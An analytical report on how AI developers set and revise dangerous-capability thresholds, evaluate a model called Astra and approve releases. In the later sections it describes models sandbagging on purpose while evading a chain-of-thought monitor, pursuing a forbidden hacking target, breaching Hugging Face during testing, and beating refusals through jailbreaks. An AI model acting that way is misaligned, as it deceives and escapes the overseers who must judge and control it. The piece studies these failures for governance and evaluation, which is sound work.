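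In July Anthropic considered a less obvious case, in which the easy discoveries run out and progress would fall to a quarter of its old speed, but AI tools bring it back to where it was. The tools make research four times faster than it would be without them, but overall progress does not speed up. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, since there could be good reason to expect progress to stay steady rather than accelerate. That makes sense for a threshold meant to catch runaway self-improvement, but a company could come to depend heavily on AI to do its research without crossing it. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

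OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement requires a much larger increase in speed. A model reaches it either by being a superhuman researcher or by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its o1 model to o3. The two companies use different baselines, but a laboratory where AI had tripled the pace of progress could well be over Anthropic's threshold and under OpenAI's.

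### From safety levels to safety arguments

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, was much closer to a set of fixed rules. It defined AI Safety Levels, each with a list of controls that Anthropic had to put in place before going further, and Anthropic promised to pause if it could not. The policy also required specific testing practices, such as testing at least every three months and leaving a sixfold safety margin so that a model would not pass a threshold between tests.

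A year later, Anthropic reported several small failures to comply. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and in one area it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of compliance. In version 2.0, published in October 2024, it extended the testing interval to six months and dropped the fixed margin. It also stopped specifying tests in advance and required staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough below the thresholds. Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

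In version 2.0, Anthropic also weakened one of the triggers. Under the first policy, a model's ability to replicate and adapt autonomously would have automatically required stronger safeguards. Anthropic decided that the level it had first set was not dangerous enough to justify them, and turned the threshold into a checkpoint that called for more testing. In 2025 it added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes, but dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before reaching that level.

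By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it hard to tell whether its models had reached its threshold for automating entry-level research. On February 10 it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not, but added that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of its policy, which replaced most of the old structure. The new version used arguments that the risk was low instead of fixed lists of controls for future models. It also separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic said it could not promise to follow on its own.

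Anthropic gives two main reasons for this change. The first is a collective action problem. If a careful developer pauses while careless ones carry on, the careless ones set the pace of development, and the careful developer can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The second is that nobody yet knows enough to specify in detail the tests and safeguards that future models will need.

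Anthropic's record supports the second reason well. The company had set a testing margin that it could not reliably measure and an automatic trigger that it came to consider too sensitive. The first reason is more speculative, since Anthropic concedes that the situation behind it has not yet arisen. That reason also seems to justify only a narrower change. Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause, with an exception for when a careless rival was about to overtake it.

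Critics reply that a rule does not bind a company that can rewrite it. Williams and Freund point to the same weakness when they complain that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. A company that can revise a threshold in June, when it knows which model the threshold will delay, loses much of the benefit of having written it in January. Anthropic replaced its policy just as it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had crossed one of the old thresholds. It may have learned that the threshold was unworkable, or it may have been reluctant to face the consequences of crossing it. The dates fit either explanation, and outsiders have little way to tell which is right.

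The critics' argument is strong, but a voluntary policy still has some effect. Anthropic publishes its changes, so employees, journalists and rivals can see when it weakens a commitment. Some revisions have also added constraints. Since July 2026, for example, the policy has required Anthropic to disclose when it removes material from a public Risk Report. In the same revision, though, Anthropic stopped promising to show the full report to all staff with regular clearance, and now promises to show it to at least 200 employees. Public embarrassment hurts a company, but probably much less than delaying a flagship model for months.

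California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. It is unclear how far the law would hold Anthropic or OpenAI to the thresholds in their older policies, because Anthropic addresses the law's requirements in separate documents and OpenAI created its Frontier Governance Framework for a similar purpose.

### Clauses about competitors

Both companies have written down how a rival's conduct could affect their own safeguards. OpenAI may relax its requirements if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model at the High or Critical level without comparable protections. It must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and overall risk must not meaningfully increase.

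This clause gives the developer a limited power, written into the policy in advance, to waive its own rules. The limits are useful, but if every developer adopted the same clause, each could lower its standards to just above those of the least careful company and argue that its own change had barely affected the overall risk.

Anthropic instead sets out when competition obliges it to be more careful. Its firmest commitments concern "highly capable" models, meaning those past the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It can stop waiting if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have good safeguards, it must match them, even if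 that requires a delay. Under a weaker commitment, when a rival adopts a much better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic must make a serious effort to match it but need not delay.

Neither promise to delay covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for rewriting the policy. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it has not committed to pausing in them.

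The two policies also have opposite defaults when a company knows little about its rivals. OpenAI must keep its safeguards in place unless it has firm evidence that allows it to relax them, whereas Anthropic may go ahead unless it has firm evidence that triggers its duty to delay. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions apply, which could matter more in practice than the exact wording of the commitments.

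### Who approves a change

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board must approve them. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, but does not need its consent. Anthropic promises to publish the new version, with a record of the changes, by the day it takes effect.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or a designee makes the decision. That person also appoints the group's members. The board can reverse the decision, but if it does nothing, the change goes through, whereas at Anthropic the change would fail.

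Each company's governing bodies can change its thresholds without anyone else's agreement, and the change can take effect as soon as they approve it. Either company could therefore raise a threshold while testing a model that was about to cross it. A waiting period would make it harder for a company to weaken its rules for the sake of a particular model, though the company could still weaken them.

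### The revision OpenAI promised

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI listed the kinds of safeguards and security it expected to need for models at the High level, but it had not worked out what models at the Critical level would need. The framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

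OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a forthcoming model. During testing, a separate, unreleased model had also broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised that the company would "evolve" its safety framework to better reflect future models and the environments in which they operate. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a rewrite, prompted by OpenAI's view that the framework no longer fitted the systems the company was building. OpenAI gave no date for the new version.

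OpenAI made its decision on Astra under its existing framework. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, states that the model met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI had strengthened those safeguards over the previous few weeks, for example by isolating risky work from the internet and requiring staff to pause an activity if they could not dismiss a serious alarm within 30 minutes. In effect, it worked out much of its Critical standard after it suspected that a model had reached that level.

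It is debatable whether OpenAI followed its own instruction to halt. It stopped some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until August 28, but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. Continuing that work could comply with the framework if OpenAI had already specified adequate safeguards for it. The framework has no test for this, so OpenAI had to decide for itself.

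As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published the revised framework, so there are no new thresholds to compare with the old ones. It has published other safety documents, including *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18), which covers protections from training through to release. Its *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30) proposes a starting point for standards that AI companies could share. The proposal would set changing limits on how intelligent AI could become relative to people, and would require developers to demonstrate "sufficient safeguards" before going beyond each of a series of capability thresholds.

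In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title, the education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That may be too harsh, since a threshold that several companies shared would be harder for any one of them to rewrite alone. But the companies would still have to agree on what "sufficient" means, which OpenAI has not managed to define precisely in its own framework.

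## Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold

OpenAI's Critical level for cyber capability refers to "many" hardened systems, but tests only produce percentages and working attacks on particular products. Somebody has to judge whether those results meet the policy's description. When OpenAI faced that decision over Astra in 2026, it took 25 days to get from suspicion to a firm finding, and it published enough of the evidence for outsiders to follow most of the steps.

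### From test scores to a finding

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework provides for two kinds of test. The company runs automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations, on every model the framework covers. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI chose beforehand as a sign that a model may have reached a given capability. If the company wants stronger evidence, it can do a "deep dive", in which experts might try to get the model to do dangerous work, for example, or an outside laboratory might study how much the model helps people with experiments.

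OpenAI staff compile the automated results into a report for the company's Safety Advisory Group. The group can find that the model has crossed the capability threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deep dive. A high score alone does not determine the finding, because OpenAI also relies on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including judgment about how good the tests were.

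Setting the indicative thresholds also takes judgment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a virology test with 322 questions about laboratory problems. A group of 36 experts averaged 22 percent. OpenAI set the threshold at 31 percent, rounding up the score of the expert at the 78th percentile, but it could have used the average instead. Astra scored 56 percent, so the choice made no difference in this case.

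OpenAI had less information on which to base its thresholds for the Critical level in biology, where the tests involve tasks such as predicting how a virus that infects bacteria will mutate. It set three of the four thresholds partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and it describes all four as preliminary.

### The evidence on Astra

On August 7, after a few days of testing, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. On September 1, it concluded that the model met the threshold. Two days later, after judging the safeguards sufficient, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) identifies it as the company's first model at that level.

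Astra's most striking score was 100 percent on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives the faulty code, the fix and a short description, and must write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to make the browser engine do what an attacker wants. The model gets five attempts at each flaw and earns full marks if any attempt lets it run code of its choosing.

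OpenAI suspected that contamination had inflated the score, meaning that Astra had learned about old flaws during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the 2023 flaw it had been given. It then recalled a different flaw, catalogued in 2024, and used that instead. The hack was still impressive, but it showed that Astra could do well on the test partly from memory.

OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 39 percent. During the test, it also found and used two zero-days, flaws that the software's maintainers did not know about. Astra could not have memorised those, so finding them was arguably better evidence than its score on either version of the test.

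The expert trials matched the wording of the threshold most closely. OpenAI's security specialists gave Astra a goal, the source code of a widely used product and some standard tools. Astra could search the web and run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. The specialists supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not suggest ideas or steer the research.

Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours. The specialists then discovered that this version lacked some of the protections in the official release, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. The finished attack worked when the browser opened a web page file, and it let Astra run commands on the computer itself. In a separate trial, Astra took less than 12 hours to find new flaws in a hardened operating system and turn an ordinary user account into one with full control.

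Irregular, an outside security company, was somewhat less alarmed. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. The model found zero-days in a widely used database and a modern phone, but it did not succeed against any fully hardened target. It also exploited a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the surrounding layer of protection, so the attack alone would not have taken over a normal browser.

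| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (41 older browser flaws) | 100% | 78.5% |
| New version of ExploitBench (20 recent browser flaws) | 39.0% | 5.5% |
| ExploitGym (869 known flaws in various software) | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| SRE-Bench (working out what a program does without its source code, one attempt) | 88.0% | 55.9% |
| Irregular's FrontierCyber (226 tasks on real products) | 38% | 15% |

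### What no score could settle

The table shows that Astra was much better than Sol at every task, but not that it was Critical. OpenAI gives no Critical threshold for any of these cyber tests, and it's hard to see how the company could have chosen one. A model that exploited 39 percent of recent browser flaws might threaten every browser, or it might depend on flaws that somebody else had already found and described.

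Somebody at OpenAI first had to decide how far to discount the perfect score. It deserved some weight, because many computers run outdated software and attackers can also benefit from a model's memory of old flaws. But the threshold concerns unknown flaws, so OpenAI was right to look for evidence that memory couldn't explain.

The specialists then had to decide whether the first browser attack counted. An automated grader would probably have recorded a success after 29 hours, since Astra had completed the assigned task. Noticing the missing protections required knowledge of the product. The correction didn't change the result in this case, but it could have.

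It was harder to judge whether the model could attack "many" systems. In its account of the expert trials, OpenAI describes attacks on one browser and one operating system. Irregular's results add a database and a phone, among other products, but Irregular did not regard its successes as attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI evidently inferred that a model able to break two of the best-defended kinds of software could break many others. That seems reasonable, since browsers and operating systems receive far more attention from security researchers than most critical systems do, but a stricter reader could have asked for successful attacks on more products first.

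A model can also reach the Critical level by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish. Irregular tested a related ability with ten long attack scenarios. Astra succeeded at least once in nine of them, and in 59 percent of attempts on average. But OpenAI summarised its finding by describing Astra's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws. It did not have to decide whether Astra had also met the other condition, because meeting either one is enough.

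OpenAI also had to reconcile its own trials with Irregular's, which used different conditions. For example, OpenAI let Astra use the web, while Irregular kept it off the public internet. More importantly, a success is stronger evidence than a failure, because one working attack on a hardened browser proves that a model can produce such an attack, while a failed attempt shows only that it did not succeed that time, with those tools.

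A few failures are weak evidence that a model can't solve a type of challenge. Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges, which Irregular calls "Elite". If Astra had a 35 percent chance of solving each one, independently of the others, the chance of failing all seven would be 0.65^7, or about 5 percent. A result of zero out of seven is therefore just about compatible with a model that would solve a third of such challenges. Ruling out a success rate as low as 5 percent with the same confidence would take about 59 failures in a row.

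### "Cannot rule out" and "has been shown"

OpenAI's statement on August 7 was much weaker than its finding on September 1, but it was enough for the company to begin monitoring all of Astra's work with software tools and to pause internal work on the model that did not meet new security requirements. If OpenAI had waited for proof, a possibly Critical model would have run under weaker controls for more than three weeks.

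The two burdens of proof lead to different decisions in the earlier example of 100 models, where almost half of the 17 flagged models were dangerous. The test could not establish whether any particular flagged model was dangerous. A company that acts only on proof of danger would add no safeguards to the 17 without further evidence, while a company that must rule out danger would add them to all 17. About 2 percent of the models that passed were dangerous too, so the stricter company would also have to decide whether that was low enough.

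Anthropic's 2024 policy required the company to apply stronger safeguards unless staff could show that a model was far enough below a threshold. Under this rule, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which none of its earlier models had needed. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet determined whether the model required them.

The main concern was biological and other weapons of mass destruction. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said Opus 4 had been better than earlier models at advising novices on how to make biological weapons in internal tests. Anthropic called its decision "precautionary and provisional" because it could not clearly rule out the danger. The lower level had protected the model's weights against opportunistic thieves, while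 ASL-3 aimed to stop sophisticated criminals and other non-state attackers. Crouse's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (2025) reports that the changes included an extra filter and limits on outgoing data, so that nobody could easily copy all the weights.

Anthropic could act quickly because it had prepared. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began work on the safeguards when its best model was still Claude Sonnet 3.7, which did not need them. If the safeguards hadn't been ready, the same uncertainty would have delayed the release of Opus 4, and staff would have had a stronger incentive to conclude that the model was safe enough without them.

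OpenAI has adopted a similar practice, mostly without making it a rule. Its framework requires work on safeguards to start once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. In June 2025 it warned that its models were approaching the High level in biology, and the next month it rated ChatGPT Agent High. In December it extended the approach to cyberattacks. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* reported OpenAI's announcement that it was planning and testing "as though each new model could reach 'high' levels". Two months later OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High for cybersecurity.

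A company can reasonably treat a model as High without proof when the safeguards aren't too burdensome. Wrongly treating a model as High may lead it to refuse legitimate requests from some biologists and security researchers, but the opposite mistake could do far more harm, because the model might help somebody start an epidemic.

But the stricter burden gets harder to apply as models improve. Eventually nobody can rule out the capability in any new model, so developers treat every new model as having crossed the threshold. That seems to have happened already for the High level in biology. OpenAI still treats Astra as High as a precaution, and it notes that further laboratory studies might change its assessment. The main dispute is then about the Critical level, where a finding can halt development and a false alarm would have much more serious consequences.

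OpenAI applied a less demanding standard to biology than to cyberattacks. Astra scored below the preliminary thresholds on all four Critical biology tests, and the company concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. On one test, predicting how well altered viral shells would package, Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. The conclusion is fairly defensible, because at least one of the other tests is easier than designing a new pathogen, so a model that does badly on it probably can't do the harder task. But OpenAI did not claim to have ruled the capability out. Under the standard it used for cyberattacks on August 7, it would have had to explain why four tests with preliminary thresholds were enough.

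Anthropic had the same difficulty ruling out that Claude Opus 4.6 could automate entry-level research. A company can accept the burden of proving that a model lacks a capability much more easily when failing to prove it leads to better filters than when it could stop the company's main work.

### How a test can mislead

A test can understate a model's ability if the testers don't try hard enough to draw it out. Sol scored 5.5 percent on the new ExploitBench questions, but OpenAI later explained in a footnote that a limit of 300 turns had lowered the score. At similar settings with fewer such interruptions, Sol scored 11.5 percent. If a rule had set the threshold at 10 percent, the turn limit would have determined whether Sol crossed it. The limit also made the score of Sol's successor, Astra, look seven times as high as Sol's, when the better comparison was a little over three times.

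OpenAI tries to avoid this by testing with its best tools, its highest settings and a version of the model that rarely refuses. It also treats any test result as a lower bound, because users may find better methods later. This is sensible, but a committee still has to decide how much to add to the score. If the score is 25 and the threshold is 30, the committee has to guess whether an ingenious attacker with six months could make up the difference.

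A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. On SRE-Bench, Astra solved 88 percent of tasks in one attempt and 99 percent in four, while Sol solved 56 percent in one and 69 percent in four. The four-attempt scores are usually more relevant for judging danger, because an attacker can try again.

A refusal can lower a model's score even when the model knows the answer. Astra refused more of the biology questions than earlier models had, so OpenAI also calculated scores that count every refusal as correct. The table gives both scores for the four tests of the High level.

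| Biology test | Threshold | Astra's score | Counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory methods | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge relevant to weapons | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory methods | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

On the test of practical knowledge, the adjustment moved Astra from well below the threshold to well above it. This is a real example of the problem behind Goodhart's law. Safety training had lowered the score, and a company that wanted a reassuring result could have published only the 63 percent. OpenAI's adjustment probably overstates what Astra knows, because the model would surely have got some of those questions wrong, but a safety test should err in that direction.

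Training on data that resembles the test usually makes a model look more capable, as it may have done with Astra's perfect score, and so tends to produce false alarms. Companies may not try to avoid this, because a high score is also good advertising. OpenAI's launch announcement listed the ExploitBench result as one of Astra's achievements, alongside its mathematics scores. A company can therefore want a high score to show customers and a low score to show its safety committee, sometimes on the same test.

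New questions solve the problem for a while, but the next model may learn the answers once a company publishes the questions, or once the flaws they describe appear in news reports and code repositories. Private questions last longer, but they can also reveal their answers in unexpected ways. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to pick which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many were correct. Some unfinished versions inferred that there was only one because a setting in the test's software contained the phrase "single_true".

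The timing of a test can matter as much as its content. A company that tests an early version of a model may miss abilities that appear with further training, and a dishonest company could choose an early version for that reason. If a company waits for the finished model, any alarming result will come after the launch date has been set. OpenAI's framework requires tests before release but lets the company select "an appropriate checkpoint" for any testing during development.

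Test results also go out of date quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures models' cyber ability by how long human experts would need to do the tasks the models can complete. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of tasks leading models could complete 80 percent of the time was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the tasks become almost two and a half times as long in six months, the longest gap between tests that Anthropic allowed itself in its 2024 policy. Two models have since exceeded the trend by a wide margin, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

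Models are improving so fast that tests become saturated, meaning that the best models score close to the maximum and the test can no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. On a set of hacking puzzles, OpenAI's models went from 27 percent in August 2025 to 76 percent in November. By the time of Astra, the company had retired the two main tests it used for the High level in cyber capability. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* recounts that the institute has had to build steadily harder tests since 2023. By May 2026, the newest models were becoming too capable for those tests too.

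A saturated test can still support a finding that a model is at least High, but it can't help determine whether the model is Critical, and a replacement test has no track record. Three of OpenAI's four Critical biology tests were new with Astra, so little past experience showed what a worrying score looked like. Changing the tests just before a release also invites suspicion that the company picked ones its model would pass. OpenAI reduced that suspicion by publishing Astra's results on the two tests it was retiring. Astra was below the old thresholds too, so the change did not affect the outcome.

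A model might deliberately do worse when it recognises a test, so a low score is weaker evidence that the model is below a threshold than a high score is that the model has crossed it.

### Whether experts correct the faults

OpenAI's staff caught many of these problems by looking at what the model had done. They read the record in which Astra recalled the wrong flaw, noticed that the browser was missing protections and found the telltale label in the protein test. They also found that the public grader for another cyber test could not reliably identify which flaw an attack had used, so they built a better one. In each case they could name a specific fault that someone else could confirm. Meehl thought experts were good at spotting exceptions of this kind.

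Expert judgment is less convincing when no one can check it. The survey of 14 experts produced exact thresholds, such as 0.75 on a test of how coronaviruses enter cells, but no one has seen what a hostile laboratory can do with a model that scores 0.75. The exact number makes the finding look more like a measurement than it is. The committee might do better to admit that it is making an informed guess, so that people know to question it.

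People may also look harder for faults in results they dislike. A team hoping for a quick release has a strong reason to question a score of 100 percent, and much less reason to question a low one. Astra scored zero on the retired protein test, while Sol, a weaker model in most respects, scored 7.6 percent. In its system card, OpenAI explains the leaked label but not Astra's zero. As a simple precaution, the same people could investigate both surprisingly high and surprisingly low scores, before they know how the result would affect the decision.

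In the cyber case, OpenAI's judgment led to the conclusion that was less convenient for the company. It questioned its most dramatic score, looked for better evidence and still found that Astra was Critical, even though Irregular had seen no success against fully hardened targets. That counts in OpenAI's favour. But the evidence was unusually strong by then, and after watching the model break into a hardened browser, OpenAI would have found it hard to argue otherwise. Outsiders can't repeat the trials, because OpenAI withheld the names of the products and the details of the attacks. It had a good reason to do so, since some users may not yet have installed the fixes.

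Close calls test a committee's judgment better than clear cases do, and OpenAI faced one over AI self-improvement. Astra solved 32 of 41 real bugs from the company's own research, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI judged this result to be below its indicative threshold and concluded that Astra was not yet as useful as giving every researcher a highly performant engineering assistant, which the High level requires. That conclusion is debatable, because many researchers would value an assistant that could fix three-quarters of their hardest bugs. OpenAI could reply that debugging is only part of the job and that Astra still failed on some of the difficult cases. It also had little to gain from a low rating, because Astra's results in biology and cyber capability already required the same level of security. But OpenAI supplied the bugs, set the threshold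 and made the judgment itself, and people rarely have a reason to re-examine a finding that a model is below a threshold.

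## Who signs the release inside a company

OpenAI's framework allows the release of a model with Critical capability if the safeguards are good enough. So after the company found that Astra had Critical cyber capability, somebody still had to judge the safeguards and accept the remaining risk. At the large developers, one or two senior people usually make the final decision. The companies differ in who advises those people, who can stop them and how much they have to write down.

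### From the safety staff to the signature

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group receives one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards. The safeguards report lists the ways the model could cause severe harm and the protection against each one, gives evidence that the protections work, and estimates the remaining risk. The group can then ask for more tests or recommend release, a narrower release or stronger safeguards. OpenAI tells the group to keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

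At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee decides whether to release a model, as with changes to the company's Preparedness Framework, and the decision stands unless the board reverses it. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the leadership can decide without it, and the group has no power to "filibuster". Its members serve one-year terms, and the leadership picks its chair, who has the last word on what the group recommends. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review a decision afterwards, but to stop OpenAI from publishing a model's weights, the board would have to act before the launch.

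Anthropic's process centers on a periodic Risk Report. The company's experts write it, colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and trusted outsiders usually comment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make what Anthropic calls the "ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or deploy. They must promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but normally neither body has to agree. The policy doesn't cover a disagreement between the two signatories, but the officer's separate duty to approve deployment decisions suggests that either could block one.

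The exception concerns marginal risk. Suppose Anthropic concluded that the AI industry was imposing a high level of risk on the world, but that its own models added little because rivals had similar ones. If that argument played a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust would both have to approve the Risk Report. The extra check is useful here because it is easy to believe that "somebody else will do it anyway" when a delay is expensive. Its weakness is that the policy doesn't specify who decides whether the argument played a "major" role, so that decision presumably falls first to the two people whose judgment the extra approval is meant to check.

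Anthropic may release several models between one Risk Report and the next. It must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model it considers only slightly more capable, the last report can serve as the risk analysis, but the Responsible Scaling Officer still has to approve the deployment.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* gives most of the authority to the company's Chief AI Officer, who oversees both the testing of models and the decision to deploy them. This officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk first assign a risk level to the model without its safeguards. After the safeguards are in place, other teams review the remaining risk. One passage lets either the officer or the director approve deployment, but another requires the officer's approval. The difference may not matter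 much in practice, since the officer supervises the director, but the framework should be clear about who may release a dangerous model. Meta's board oversees compliance in general but has no stated role in approving a particular model.

Google DeepMind and xAI have been less specific about which people approve a release. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, staff write a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. The model can go on general release only after an appropriate governance body finds the argument adequate. The company has several such bodies, including an AGI Safety Council. In its August 2025 framework, xAI planned to give each main area of risk an "owner" but did not say who approves a release. In a safety index covered by Axios, xAI placed far behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind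 and was found to lack commitments to safety monitoring.

| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | Are reasons recorded? | Person or role? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designee | Board | Yes, with a public summary for major releases | Role; the designee may be anyone |
| Anthropic | Internal experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust must approve if marginal risk plays a major role | Yes, in the Risk Report, with some redactions | Two roles |
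| Meta | Research, product and review teams | Chief AI Officer; in one passage, the Director of Alignment and Risk can also approve | Board has general oversight only | Yes, in a published preparedness report | Two roles |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Staff who write the safety case | A governance body | Not specified | Yes, in the safety case | A body |
| xAI (2025) | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | "Owners" for areas of risk |

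None of these policies names a person. That is normal, since people change jobs and anyone can look up a company's chief executive. It becomes a problem when the policy allows a designee or leaves the choice to a committee, because outsiders then can't work out who made a particular decision.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet legal requirements, usefully requires the company to write down why a model's remaining risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might stop holding. OpenAI must also consider smaller disasters than its main framework does, down to a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But the document assigns responsibility to two companies, OpenAI OpCo LLC and OpenAI Ireland Limited, so a regulator could use it to decide whom to fine but not to identify the person who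 misjudged the risk.

### Whether Astra's safeguards were good enough

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The figure it featured most prominently came from a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving help it should refuse. Astra refused 91.5 percent of the disallowed cyber requests in the test, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

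The improvement is real, but the comparison somewhat overstates it. Other AI models had written the prompts specifically to defeat earlier OpenAI models, so Sol was bound to do badly. To make sure Astra had not simply learned the attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model it had not used to produce Astra's training data. It also ran a harder test, in which the attacker could adjust its approach after each answer, and Astra again did better than its predecessors.

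A refusal rate of 91.5 percent means about 1 attack in 12 succeeded. If each attempt had the same independent chance of succeeding, someone who tried 20 different prompts would have an 83 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.915^20). Refusals alone would be a poor defence against a determined criminal.

However, the test measured only the model's own refusals. In the finished product, separate monitoring software reads conversations and can block an answer. Suppose, purely for illustration, that this software catches 99 percent of the attacks that get past the model. The chance that an attempt beats both layers is then 0.085 × 0.01, or about 1 in 1,200. Someone making 1,000 attempts would still probably succeed at least once, but OpenAI would have many opportunities to notice and ban the account first.

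That calculation assumes the two layers fail independently. If a trick that gets past the model also gets past the monitor, the second layer adds very little. For this reason, OpenAI trains its model's refusals on biology separately from its monitoring software. The person judging the safeguards has to estimate how well this separation works, because multiplying the failure rates may make the risk look much lower than the evidence justifies.

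OpenAI also restricted who could use Astra's most dangerous skills. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cyber work. More security professionals were to get access later through a vetted programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI found that Astra completed 92 percent of requests to write proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a flaw is usable, with this access and 2.4 percent without it. Much of the remaining risk therefore depends on whether OpenAI approves the right people and whether they keep their accounts secure.

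OpenAI then looked for ways around all the safeguards together. Its automated search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and the company added protections against them. Four outside firms also tried, and found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI announced on September 1 that the safeguards were sufficient, while a new round of its own testing was still under way, and released the model two days later.

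Some of the evidence counted against release. OpenAI watches for misbehaviour partly by having software read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Astra was much better than Sol at controlling what this reasoning revealed. In one experiment, OpenAI told both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge on purpose, without getting caught. A monitor that could read only the reasoning caught Sol nearly every time, but Astra in fewer than 11 percent of cases. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to hide its abilities.

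Yet Astra also seemed less inclined to misbehave. OpenAI gave both models extremely hard hacking tasks and left a tempting but forbidden target nearby. Sol went after the target in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. The company's leaders had a model that behaved better than its predecessor but could also hide bad behaviour more effectively. There is no agreed way to weigh these facts, so somebody had to decide that the better behaviour mattered more, even though a model that recognises a test may behave well only while the test lasts. On September 9, six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the system card's discussion of this weakness, noting that a model isn't shown to be reliable just because no failures were observed.

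The system card gives no passing threshold for the jailbreak test. This is a little surprising, because under OpenAI's framework, staff are supposed to choose an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard and a way to measure it. Without a published threshold, a reader can't tell whether 85 percent would have been enough, or whether 95 percent would have been a reason for more confidence.

A company can publish a numerical limit for release, as xAI did in its 2025 framework, which required that a model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests. But the difficulty of the requests matters at least as much as the number. Astra would exceed xAI's limit on OpenAI's jailbreak prompts, where it complied 8.5 percent of the time, though it could easily stay under the limit on direct requests with no attempt to trick it.

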